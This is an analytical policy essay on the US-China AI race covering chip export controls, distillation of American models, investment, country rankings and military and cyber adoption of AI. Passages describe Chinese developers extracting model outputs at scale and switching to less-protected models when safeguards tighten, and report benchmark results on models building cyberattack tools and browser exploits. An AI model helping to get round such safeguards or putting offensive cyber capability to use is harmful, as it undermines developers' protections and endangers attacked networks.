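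The effects may already be visible. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips abroad. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them all, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The sources are unnamed, and AI models are often late for ordinary reasons.

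By a rough calculation, such a delay would add three months to the average gap. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12. If each new model still came out equally far behind the American frontier, the average gap would grow from the present six or seven months to nine or ten, close to the projection by Tom's Hardware. The calculation holds only if no other Chinese company narrows the gap between those releases. DeepSeek, for one, has been moving to Huawei chips and may depend less on rented ones.

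### Distillation

Distillation mostly helps with post-training. A developer that lacks good examples of a difficult skill, such as repairing a large program, can collect them from a model that already has it. The developer then doesn't have to find out by experiment how to produce that behaviour. The answers are especially useful if they include the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is why American companies increasingly hide it.

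On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Beijing called such accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The same month, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

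On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report, finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen also warn that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is hardly different from six, so the example is better evidence that dangerous capabilities spread quickly than that the gap has closed.

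There is good evidence that the practice exists, but much less evidence of how much it contributes. The number of exchanges does not show what the developers did with the answers. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would produce 200 billion tokens, which is little next to the trillions used in pre-training but a lot for specialised post-training. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This suggests that it was trained on answers collected from Claude, though it could also have picked up the name from Claude's answers on the public internet. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic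 загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

The recent delays are more informative because they suggest what happens when distillation gets harder. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said better safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was delayed. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If this is right, distillation matters a good deal but is difficult to stop, since a developer can switch to whichever strong model is least protected.

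Chan nevertheless told Congress that distillation could not fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. McGuire, who is more hostile to distillation, agrees that it replaces only part of training. He argues that the United States should therefore make the rest as hard as possible by cutting off China's access to chips.

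A developer that depended on distillation would stay behind because it cannot copy a model before it has access to it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March. A Chinese developer then needs two months to collect the model's answers and two more to train and test its own model, which comes out in July. Even a perfect copy would be six months behind, and the American company would have spent those months on its next model. The follower can shorten the delay by working faster but cannot remove it, and it cannot copy the leader's best model if the leader never releases it.

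This limit applies only to skills that come from the stronger model. A developer can add its own training and overtake that model at particular tasks, or combine what several models do best. A developer can therefore use distillation to stay close behind cheaply, but not to take a general lead.

### Talent, electricity and data

People who expect China to catch up often point to its researchers. Chinese researchers made up up to half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu.

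Qian replies that such cases are exceptions. Of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at one in 2025. Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for trying out ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

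The figure of 87 is strong evidence against a mass return, but it doesn't cover people who never left China, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train good researchers at home. The figure also shows how much the American lead depends on immigrants from China. Tighter immigration rules could weaken that advantage, but Qian doubts that this would happen quickly enough to change who leads in the next few years.

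China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but the surplus is of little use for now without more chips. Industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and Qian notes that China has less per person. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Electricity could matter more in the 2030s if Chinese chip production rises and American companies struggle to connect new data centres to the grid.

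The argument about data is similar. China has a large population, extensive surveillance and a government that treats data as a strategic asset, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting what their users write. Bulk data also matters less as pre-training takes a smaller share of compute. Qian cites an estimate that this share falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Post-training depends more on specialised tasks and expert answers, some of which Chinese labs still buy. The House committees found that American firms help supply this material, so Washington could restrict that trade too.

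### Money

In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The website *US vs China* takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index and contrasts them with the 2.7-point gap on the chatbot leaderboard. That leaderboard is a poor guide to how well models do difficult work, so the gap is weak evidence for the site's suggestion that China achieved nearly the same result for a fraction of the money.

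The investment figures also probably understate China's spending. They cover private investment, so most state funding should fall outside them, though a state fund's stake in a private company might be counted. Chan mentions a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion, and AI Central describes a state semiconductor fund of $47.5 billion, launched in 2024. Adding both in full to China's private total gives about $198 billion, still less than the American figure for one year. China's true annual total would be much lower, because such funds spend their money over several years and also invest in other technologies.

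Figures for private investment also leave out much of what large companies spend from their own revenue. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. The United States therefore outspends China on every available measure. More money would help China narrow the gap only if it had something to spend the money on, and even a Chinese company with unlimited funds could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

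### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems can write code and help run experiments, so a company with better AI may improve its AI faster. This feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think a small lead could become a large one. Qian lists it among the ways Americans hope to widen the gap.

How much the gap would grow depends on whether one measures it in capability or in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 12 points a year on some index and the United States is six months, or six points, ahead. At 160 points, AI becomes good enough to double the speed of research. The United States gets there first and gains 12 points in the next six months. When China reaches 160 and speeds up as well, the gap has doubled to 12 points but is still six months long.

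The same holds for any rule under which a country's speed of progress depends only on its own current capability. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t) and the follower is behind by a time d, the follower's capability is C(t − d), and d never changes. The faster C grows, the larger the gap in capability for the same delay. This could matter greatly, because the leader might gain an important new ability in the time it once took to make a modest improvement.

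The delay itself will grow only if the leader improves faster than the follower later does from the same level. More compute could make that happen, because AI systems doing research need chips for themselves and for their experiments. Secrecy could too, if the leader used its best models internally and the follower could neither copy nor use them. Other factors could slow or prevent this growth. Chinese researchers can use good models that are already public, and a shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much AI assistance speeds up research anywhere.

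The record so far does not show the delay growing. It averaged seven months up to 2025 and was still six or seven at the end of 2026, although American companies had the better models throughout. The trend in the capability gap is less clear. On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese models were gaining on American ones up to July 2026, the opposite of what compounding would produce, but by late 2026 they were 18 points behind on a revised version. The new tests, the safeguards against distillation and a run of strong American releases are simpler explanations for this than compounding, though it could be an early sign of compounding.

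### What would show the forecasts wrong

The forecast of a wider gap would look wrong if Moonshot released Kimi K4 by the middle of 2027 and the model was no more than six months behind the best American one. If BIS granted most of the licences due by 17 February, Chinese companies would have kept their rented chips, so an unchanged gap would be little evidence of whether restrictions work. A late release is weak evidence either way unless outsiders also test how good the model is.

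The view that distillation explains most of China's progress would be hard to defend if American companies effectively blocked distillation for a year and Chinese models still kept pace. It would be more plausible if Chinese models, even those from companies with enough chips, fell behind mainly in the skills that developers usually distil, such as programming and using tools.

Chan judges Chinese independence by how well models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If a model trained only on Chinese chips came within six months of the American frontier, that would suggest the chip figures overstate China's handicap. Epoch AI's production forecast would be wrong if Huawei made several million H100-equivalents in 2028 with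 Chinese memory. If Chinese labs still chose Nvidia chips whenever they could in the early 2030s, the argument that export controls speed up China's independence would look weak.

If China's delay in matching American models lengthened over several generations while its access to chips and American model outputs stayed about the same, that would suggest the American lead was compounding. If that access also shrank, either compounding or the reduced access could explain the longer delay.

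## Where do other countries stand?

Every other country is well behind the United States and China in frontier models, but rankings differ on which comes next because they combine different measures. India was third in Stanford's 2025 ranking, according to Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up*. In the Observer's Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started, Singapore is third and India 17th, according to Taiwan News.

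### How composite rankings work

A composite index turns many statistics into one score per country. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, set out the method behind Stanford's ranking, which at that time used 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars, for 36 countries. They first put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

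The lowest and highest values are those found across all countries in the index. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's total is the weighted average of its pillars.

The weights can decide the order. In this invented example, Country A has the better model, while Country B publishes more research and uses AI more:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of best model (normalised) | 80 | 30 |
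| Publications (normalised) | 20 | 70 |
| Use by the population (normalised) | 30 | 70 |
| Total with weights of 60% model, 20% publications, 20% use | 58 | 46 |
| Total with weights of 20% model, 60% publications, 20% use | 34 | 62 |
| Total with weights of 20% model, 20% publications, 60% use | 38 | 62 |

A ranks ahead only when model quality gets more than about 47% of the total weight, assuming publications and use split the rest equally.

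In Stanford's 2024 edition, four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool used the median. The number of notable models a country produced made up about 3.7% of its score, the same as its median internet download speed. Publications and citations made up about 12%. No indicator measured how good a country's best model was. The team considered including the share of businesses that use AI but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries. The score is a reasonable measure of how much AI activity a country has but a poor guide to who could build a frontier model.

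Normalisation also means that a rise in American investment can change the overall order of other countries, such as France and Germany. Private AI investment in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, so the United States scored 100 on that indicator and China about 12. If American investment had doubled, China's score would have fallen to about 6, and the differences among all the other countries on that indicator would have halved.

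The United States clearly led the 2023 ranking with 70 points, followed by China with 40 and the United Kingdom with 27. But only nine points separated the United Kingdom from Singapore in tenth place, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can reorder countries this close together. In their per-capita ranking, Luxembourg came first and the United States third.

Population probably explains much of the disagreement about India. Stanford's main ranking relies heavily on national totals, which favour a country with very many researchers and programmers. The Tortoise index combines totals with capacity relative to population and economy, according to Security Informed (2024). Stanford has also changed its method. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024, and AI Spectrum India reports that it cut the indicators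 used for scoring from 42 to 23, so the weights quoted above do not apply exactly to the edition in which India came third.

Other weights can move the United States out of first place. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion article, gives equal weight to six subjects, including utilities, connectivity and "operational sovereignty". It ranks China first, South Korea second and the United States tenth, one place behind France.

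### The best models from elsewhere

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable models by country, using models that Epoch AI selects by criteria such as technical advances and citations. The table compares that count with the two composite rankings. A dash means the published chart or top-ten list does not include the country.

| | Notable models, 2025 | Stanford rank, 2023 data | Observer rank |
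|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| France | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | – | 8 |
| Singapore | – | 10 | 3 |
| India | – | 4 | 17 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 5 | 10 |
| Japan | – | 9 | 11 |
| Israel | – | – | 7 |

For countries in the middle of the table, the composite rankings are a poor guide to model building. Singapore ranks third in the Observer index but does not appear in the chart of notable models. However, 61% of its population uses AI, about twice the American share, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

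France has the best-known developer outside the two leaders, Mistral. When Mistral released its Large 3 model in December 2025, it reported that the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on the chatbot leaderboard Stanford used for its 2.7% figure. Most of the higher-ranked models came from several Chinese companies, which compete with Mistral most directly in this category. Part of the gap arose because Large 3 does not reason step by step before answering, and it ranked second among open-weight models of that type. The best closed American models were further ahead.

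South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, more than any other country outside the top two, and LG AI Research made four of them. The government also runs a competition for state support to build a domestic model. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. K2 Think is similarly hard to count as a purely Emirati model. A university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released it in September 2025 after further training a Qwen model. A country can build a useful system quickly and cheaply this way, but doing so shows little about whether it could build one without Chinese weights.

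The other contenders mostly aim at particular customers or languages. Canada's Cohere and Israel's AI21 Labs sell models to businesses. In February 2026, India's Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch and designed for Indian languages. Japanese companies such as NTT build models for the Japanese language. Such models can be the best choice for a bank in Toronto or a ministry in Delhi even if they are not near the frontier in general capability.

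### What the leaders need from others

Some countries with few AI models of their own control something the leading countries need. How much power this gives them depends on how soon a cut-off would hurt the buyer, whether the buyer could find another supplier, and what the seller would lose.

The Netherlands could refuse to license or service the lithography machines that only ASML makes. The full effect would take years, because factories would keep using the machines they have. The Dutch government has used this power against China, but largely at Washington's urging. ASML's most advanced machines contain American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego, so the United States can also restrict their sale. Refusing sales is also expensive for ASML, which earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China.

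China can also respond to Dutch measures by withholding chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Taiwan's position looks stronger because one of its companies, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. A halt in TSMC's production would stop new supplies to American data centres within months. Stanford's 2024 index did not include Taiwan. Taiwan ranked 16th in the Observer index, placing 7th for infrastructure but 33rd for talent. A Taiwanese official told the local press that the island mostly uses AI tools and creates few new ones.

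Taiwan has used its position mainly against weaker countries or in line with American policy. In June 2025 it required licences for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In September it announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa over a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. Using the same power against the United States would endanger the American support that Taiwan relies on for its defence. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, which will gradually reduce American dependence on factories in Taiwan.

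South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Losing access to memory might hurt a buyer faster than losing any of these other products, since every new AI chip needs it and Micron could not replace two larger rivals at short notice. But Washington, rather than Seoul, cut off China's supply by applying American rules to foreign-made memory. Both Korean companies also need American permission to bring equipment into their large factories in China.

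Japan supplies most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. It is one of the few countries to have used this kind of leverage against an advanced economy. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Tokyo tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded production at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that export restrictions work best as a threat, because imposing them gives the buyer a reason to find a substitute.

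The Gulf states offer energy, land and money, but they depend on the United States for chips, without which their data centres would have little to run. Emirati and Saudi funds can finance data centres that would take longer to build in the United States, and they could favour companies that share technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. American companies depend less on the Gulf, though they would lose money and time without it.

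### The United Kingdom and Russia

The United Kingdom has influence mainly because its government tests other countries' models. Google owns DeepMind, the leading AI company in London, and Stanford's count by organisation lists DeepMind's models under Google. The British government committed a modest $454 million to AI in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. American private investment the following year was about 630 times as much.

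The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023, has obtained early access to models that Britain could not build. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software that developers and other testers use to run such tests. Through this work, Britain learns what frontier models can do and gains some influence over how others measure danger. But companies provide early access voluntarily. If a company stopped sharing models, perhaps because it disliked the results, the institute could still test the public versions but would lose the chance to find problems before release.

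Russia is weak in frontier models. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, and its main developers, Sber and Yandex, are far from the top of international rankings. Yandex has said it started training one of its 2025 models from Qwen's weights. Fierce Network puts Russia 22nd of 24 economies. Stanford's 2024 index included Russia for its strategic importance, although too much of its data was missing. The index filled gaps with the median of all countries, so Russia's score partly reflects those medians.

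Russia's strengths are about 5,500 nuclear warheads, including retired ones, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, experienced hackers and wartime practice with drones. It can also download Chinese open-weight models. None of this would let it lead in AI, but a state can use AI in weapons or cyberattacks, or obstruct an agreement between others, without having the best model.

### What middle powers could do together

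Middle powers are countries with substantial wealth or technology that cannot match the two leading countries on their own. In 2025 and 2026, their politicians increasingly argued for acting together. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling resources and announced a €20 billion fund for four very large computing centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. She compared the project to CERN, the European physics laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued more broadly that middle powers negotiate from weakness when each deals with a great power alone, and that democracies should cooperate on AI so that they don't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

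Pooling could help because the countries' strengths are complementary. The Netherlands has lithography, South Korea has memory, France has a model developer and Canada has researchers. The leaders have gaps as well. WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development*, from a federation of technology industry associations, found that none of 105 economies reached its benchmark in every area, and that the United States fell short on talent and data. (Many of its measures adjust for size, so this does not mean that America has little of either in total.)

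Countries can also pool customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, and few developers want to give up a market of 450 million people. A less ambitious option is to control only part of the technology. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) describes how Stanford's latest report divides "AI sovereignty" into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. For example, a country that ran open-weight models in its own data centres would have some protection against a foreign supplier switching off access, without training a frontier model.

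Sceptics reply that these countries lack leverage over the two leaders. The European fund is less than a twentieth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, and it would buy mostly American chips. The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Many of the countries that control a chokepoint also depend on the United States for defence.

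China's use of rare earths, metals that it refines for most of the world, shows what effective leverage requires. After China tightened its export controls on them in 2025, the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China controlled most of the supply, could cut it off quickly and was willing to accept retaliation. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each meet some of those conditions but would find retaliation much harder to bear.

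A joint threat would be more credible, since a buyer could not turn to another country in the group and the countries could share the cost. But they would have to agree on a demand, and their interests differ. Taiwan and Japan want American protection from China, the Gulf states want American chips, and Germany wants to sell cars in both the United States and China. They are more likely to agree on something narrow, such as early access to models for testing or guaranteed supplies in a crisis, than on forcing either leader to slow down.

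## Does a lead in models become a military lead?

A better model strengthens a military only after the military has bought it, connected it to its data and weapons, and trained people to use it. A country that leads in models can lose some of its lead during this process, or even fall behind militarily. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding have explained how countries lost such leads with earlier technologies.

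### Invention and adoption

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an armed force needs money and organisational change to adopt a major innovation. The amount of money depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change means new kinds of recruits, training, tactics and careers, and it is hardest for old forces that define their task narrowly and spend little on experiments. If an innovation requires a lot of both, few countries adopt it, and those that do keep their advantage for a long time.

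Aircraft carriers are one of his examples. Britain put the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, into service in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades and gave them low priority. Many British admirals also saw carriers mainly as scouts for battleships. The American and Japanese navies kept their own aircraft and practised massed attacks from carriers. From 1926, American law required an aviator to command each carrier, so an officer could fly and still hope for a senior post. By December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers, the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the British in carrier warfare.

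A language model costs an armed force little compared with an aircraft carrier, because companies have already paid to develop it for civilian customers, but the organisational changes needed to use it can still be large. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that AI should spread quickly among armed forces willing to reorganise around it, and that the first to use it should not be the only one for long. He reached much the same conclusion in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, but made an exception for military AI with no civilian counterpart, which rivals would find harder to copy.

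In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the technologies that matter most are those that many industries can use, such as electricity, and that countries gain power by spreading them rather than by inventing them. This takes decades, because firms have to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. The countries that gain most usually have many ordinary engineers and close ties between universities and firms. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and led in much of science. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to do it. By 1914 the United States, not Germany, had replaced Britain as the leading industrial economy. Spreading technology leads to military power because a more productive economy can pay for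 larger armed forces and supply them with technicians.

Neither theory implies China will come out ahead. Ding thinks China is worse at spreading technology than its research output suggests. His theory also describes effects that take decades, so it is a poor guide to a war in the next few years.

### How much of a head start survives

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argued in June 2026 that an American lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The argument needs one more step. If both sides take five years, the side that starts seven months earlier also finishes seven months earlier, and the head start survives intact. It disappears only if the adoption times differ:

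military head start = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in models but needs 60 months to put a new capability into service, while the follower needs 48. The follower would then field the capability five months before the leader. When adoption takes years, a bureaucracy that works a fifth faster can more than make up for a lag of several months in models.

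Even an intact head start gives little military advantage if an armed force replaces its equipment slowly. A force that replaces 5% of its aircraft and vehicles each year replaces only about 3% of them in seven months. Software can change much faster, because an operator can update every copy in a week.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The strongest reply to Horowitz and Ding is that AI may do the work that made adoption slow. With earlier technologies such as aircraft carriers, people had to do that work themselves, including training the pilots. For AI, much of it consists of connecting old computer systems, writing and testing software, revising manuals and planning exercises, and a capable enough model could do a good deal of this. It could also advise commanders directly, so that a force with mediocre planners could fight as if it had good ones.

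How much time this saves depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose adoption takes six years, with two for design and software, one for testing, and three for manufacturing and training. AI that makes the design and software work ten times faster cuts the total to 4.2 years, and even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four. The saving is much larger for a capability that consists almost entirely of software, or for drones that a workshop can build in weeks.

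Some obstacles also call for decisions rather than labour. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest problem is the "gap between prototype and trusted operational use". To close it, he said, the Pentagon needs clean data, secure places to run the systems, and clear rules about who may do what and who is accountable. AI can clean data and draft rules, but someone still has to decide whether to trust its advice on where to fire. A government could trust it sooner, but would risk more accidents. The reply is therefore plausible for the near future in planning and software, but much less so for ships and aircraft.

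### What the United States has fielded

The American armed forces have used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Their best-known system, Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and detects objects in real time. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lists it as a current programme.

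In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that early users had mixed opinions of it. A chatbot for office work may save a lot of time, but it is very different from a weapon.

Most of the rest is still a plan. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered his staff to make the military an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, Department of War (2026), sets up seven projects. One is to develop swarms and other new ways of fighting with AI, and another is to build AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".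 Each project had six months to give a first demonstration, which is still far short of equipping a brigade.

Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If it managed this everywhere, American soldiers would benefit from nearly the full American lead in models, at least for tasks that need only software. Hegseth created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

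The memorandum is evidence that adoption has been slow. In it, Hegseth orders the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days, although a Pentagon memorandum had already required such catalogues in May 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has acknowledged that the department under-used AI in the past.

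OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, The Cipher Brief reports, so a unit cannot use them if the enemy cuts its connection. In the field, a weaker model on a local computer may therefore be more useful than a frontier model. The Army began a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works without a reliable connection, but it was still at an early stage in June.

The companies that build the models can also refuse some military uses. Anthropic, one of the companies behind the American lead, was the first to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued the government.

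### What China has fielded

Evidence about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mostly from its procurement notices and from the American government. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), judged that the AI features on display at China's main air show in late 2024 were either aspirational or modest. Companies advertised unmanned systems that could navigate and coordinate with one another, but most still needed people to set fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The PLA was still working out its doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for fighting with AI throughout the force.

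The Pentagon's description of Chinese weaknesses is fairly credible, because the Pentagon has some reason to exaggerate Chinese strength to justify its budget. But the description mainly covers 2024. In September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in Beijing, as described in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, though the parade is no evidence that the autonomy works.

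The procurement notices show what PLA units want. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 9,000 public requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Many involve small sums and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are experiments. None is for a major weapons system. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted systems to find American ships and submarines or to help commanders make decisions.

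The PLA values AI advice partly because it doubts the quality of its own officers. This is a practical example of the reply to Horowitz, in which AI substitutes for an organisational strength that the force lacks. It could work, but officers who plan badly may also be bad at noticing when the AI's plan is wrong.

PLA units are quick to ask for new models. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui Province sought a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack". Another unit later wanted to use DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick describe both requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, along with a third for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is enough for a laboratory but far fewer than a commercial data centre uses.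 They caution that one cannot tell from such requests how widely the PLA uses AI.

Contracts are better evidence than requests. In a separate study, CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. At least 1,560 organisations won contracts, but 11 of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the military. Beijing has a policy of "military-civil fusion" to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, but these figures suggest that the traditional suppliers still do much of the work.

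The United States therefore probably has more AI in military service, especially in intelligence analysis. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that many Chinese defence experts writing between 2020 and 2022 also worried that their side was behind in fielding it. The margin is unknown. In its March threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and warned that it was adopting the technology "at scale", but did not publicly rank the two armed forces. American forces also have two decades of data from real operations, which Hegseth considers an advantage that nobody can copy. However, much of it comes from wars against insurgents and may not help much in a naval war with China.

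### Russia and Ukraine

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has a frontier model, but both use AI in battle. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted some drones with image-recognition software that guides them to a target over the last part of the flight. The software is tiny compared with a frontier language model and runs on a cheap chip inside the drone. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. Probasco and colleagues mention it alongside Maven as an example of AI decision support.

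According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Russia and Ukraine now devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. A year earlier, the agencies had singled out Russia's battlefield use of AI, particularly against drones, Defense One notes. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that the United States is still learning from Ukraine how to adapt AI during a battle.

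Armies adopt new technology faster in war, for reasons that are hard to reproduce in peacetime. Commanders have a reason to accept unfinished equipment, engineers get fresh video to train their software on, and everyone quickly learns what works. Cheap drones are also quicker to make than advanced weapons, which, as the intelligence agencies point out, no country can keep replacing in a long and intense war.

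The war in Ukraine shows that a state far behind in models can field AI that a stronger opponent has to take seriously. It is weaker evidence about how much military advantage a lead in frontier models would give. Neither side has used AI to defeat the other, partly because each advantage lasts only until the next countermeasure. Neither has faced an enemy whose AI could plan operations or design new weapons much better than its own. Ukraine also relies on outside help for what it lacks, including commercial satellite services, and a country under blockade could not count on such help.

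### Cyber operations

Militaries can put a new model to use faster in cyber operations than in any other area. A model that can write and repair software can also look for flaws in it. Operators can start on the day they get access, and the targets are already on a network. Adoption therefore takes almost no time on either side, so nearly all of the lead in models becomes an operational lead.

UK AISI and CAISI measured this lead in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly after Moonshot announced the model. In one test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target.

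| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Average score on the exploit test | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits (of 41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

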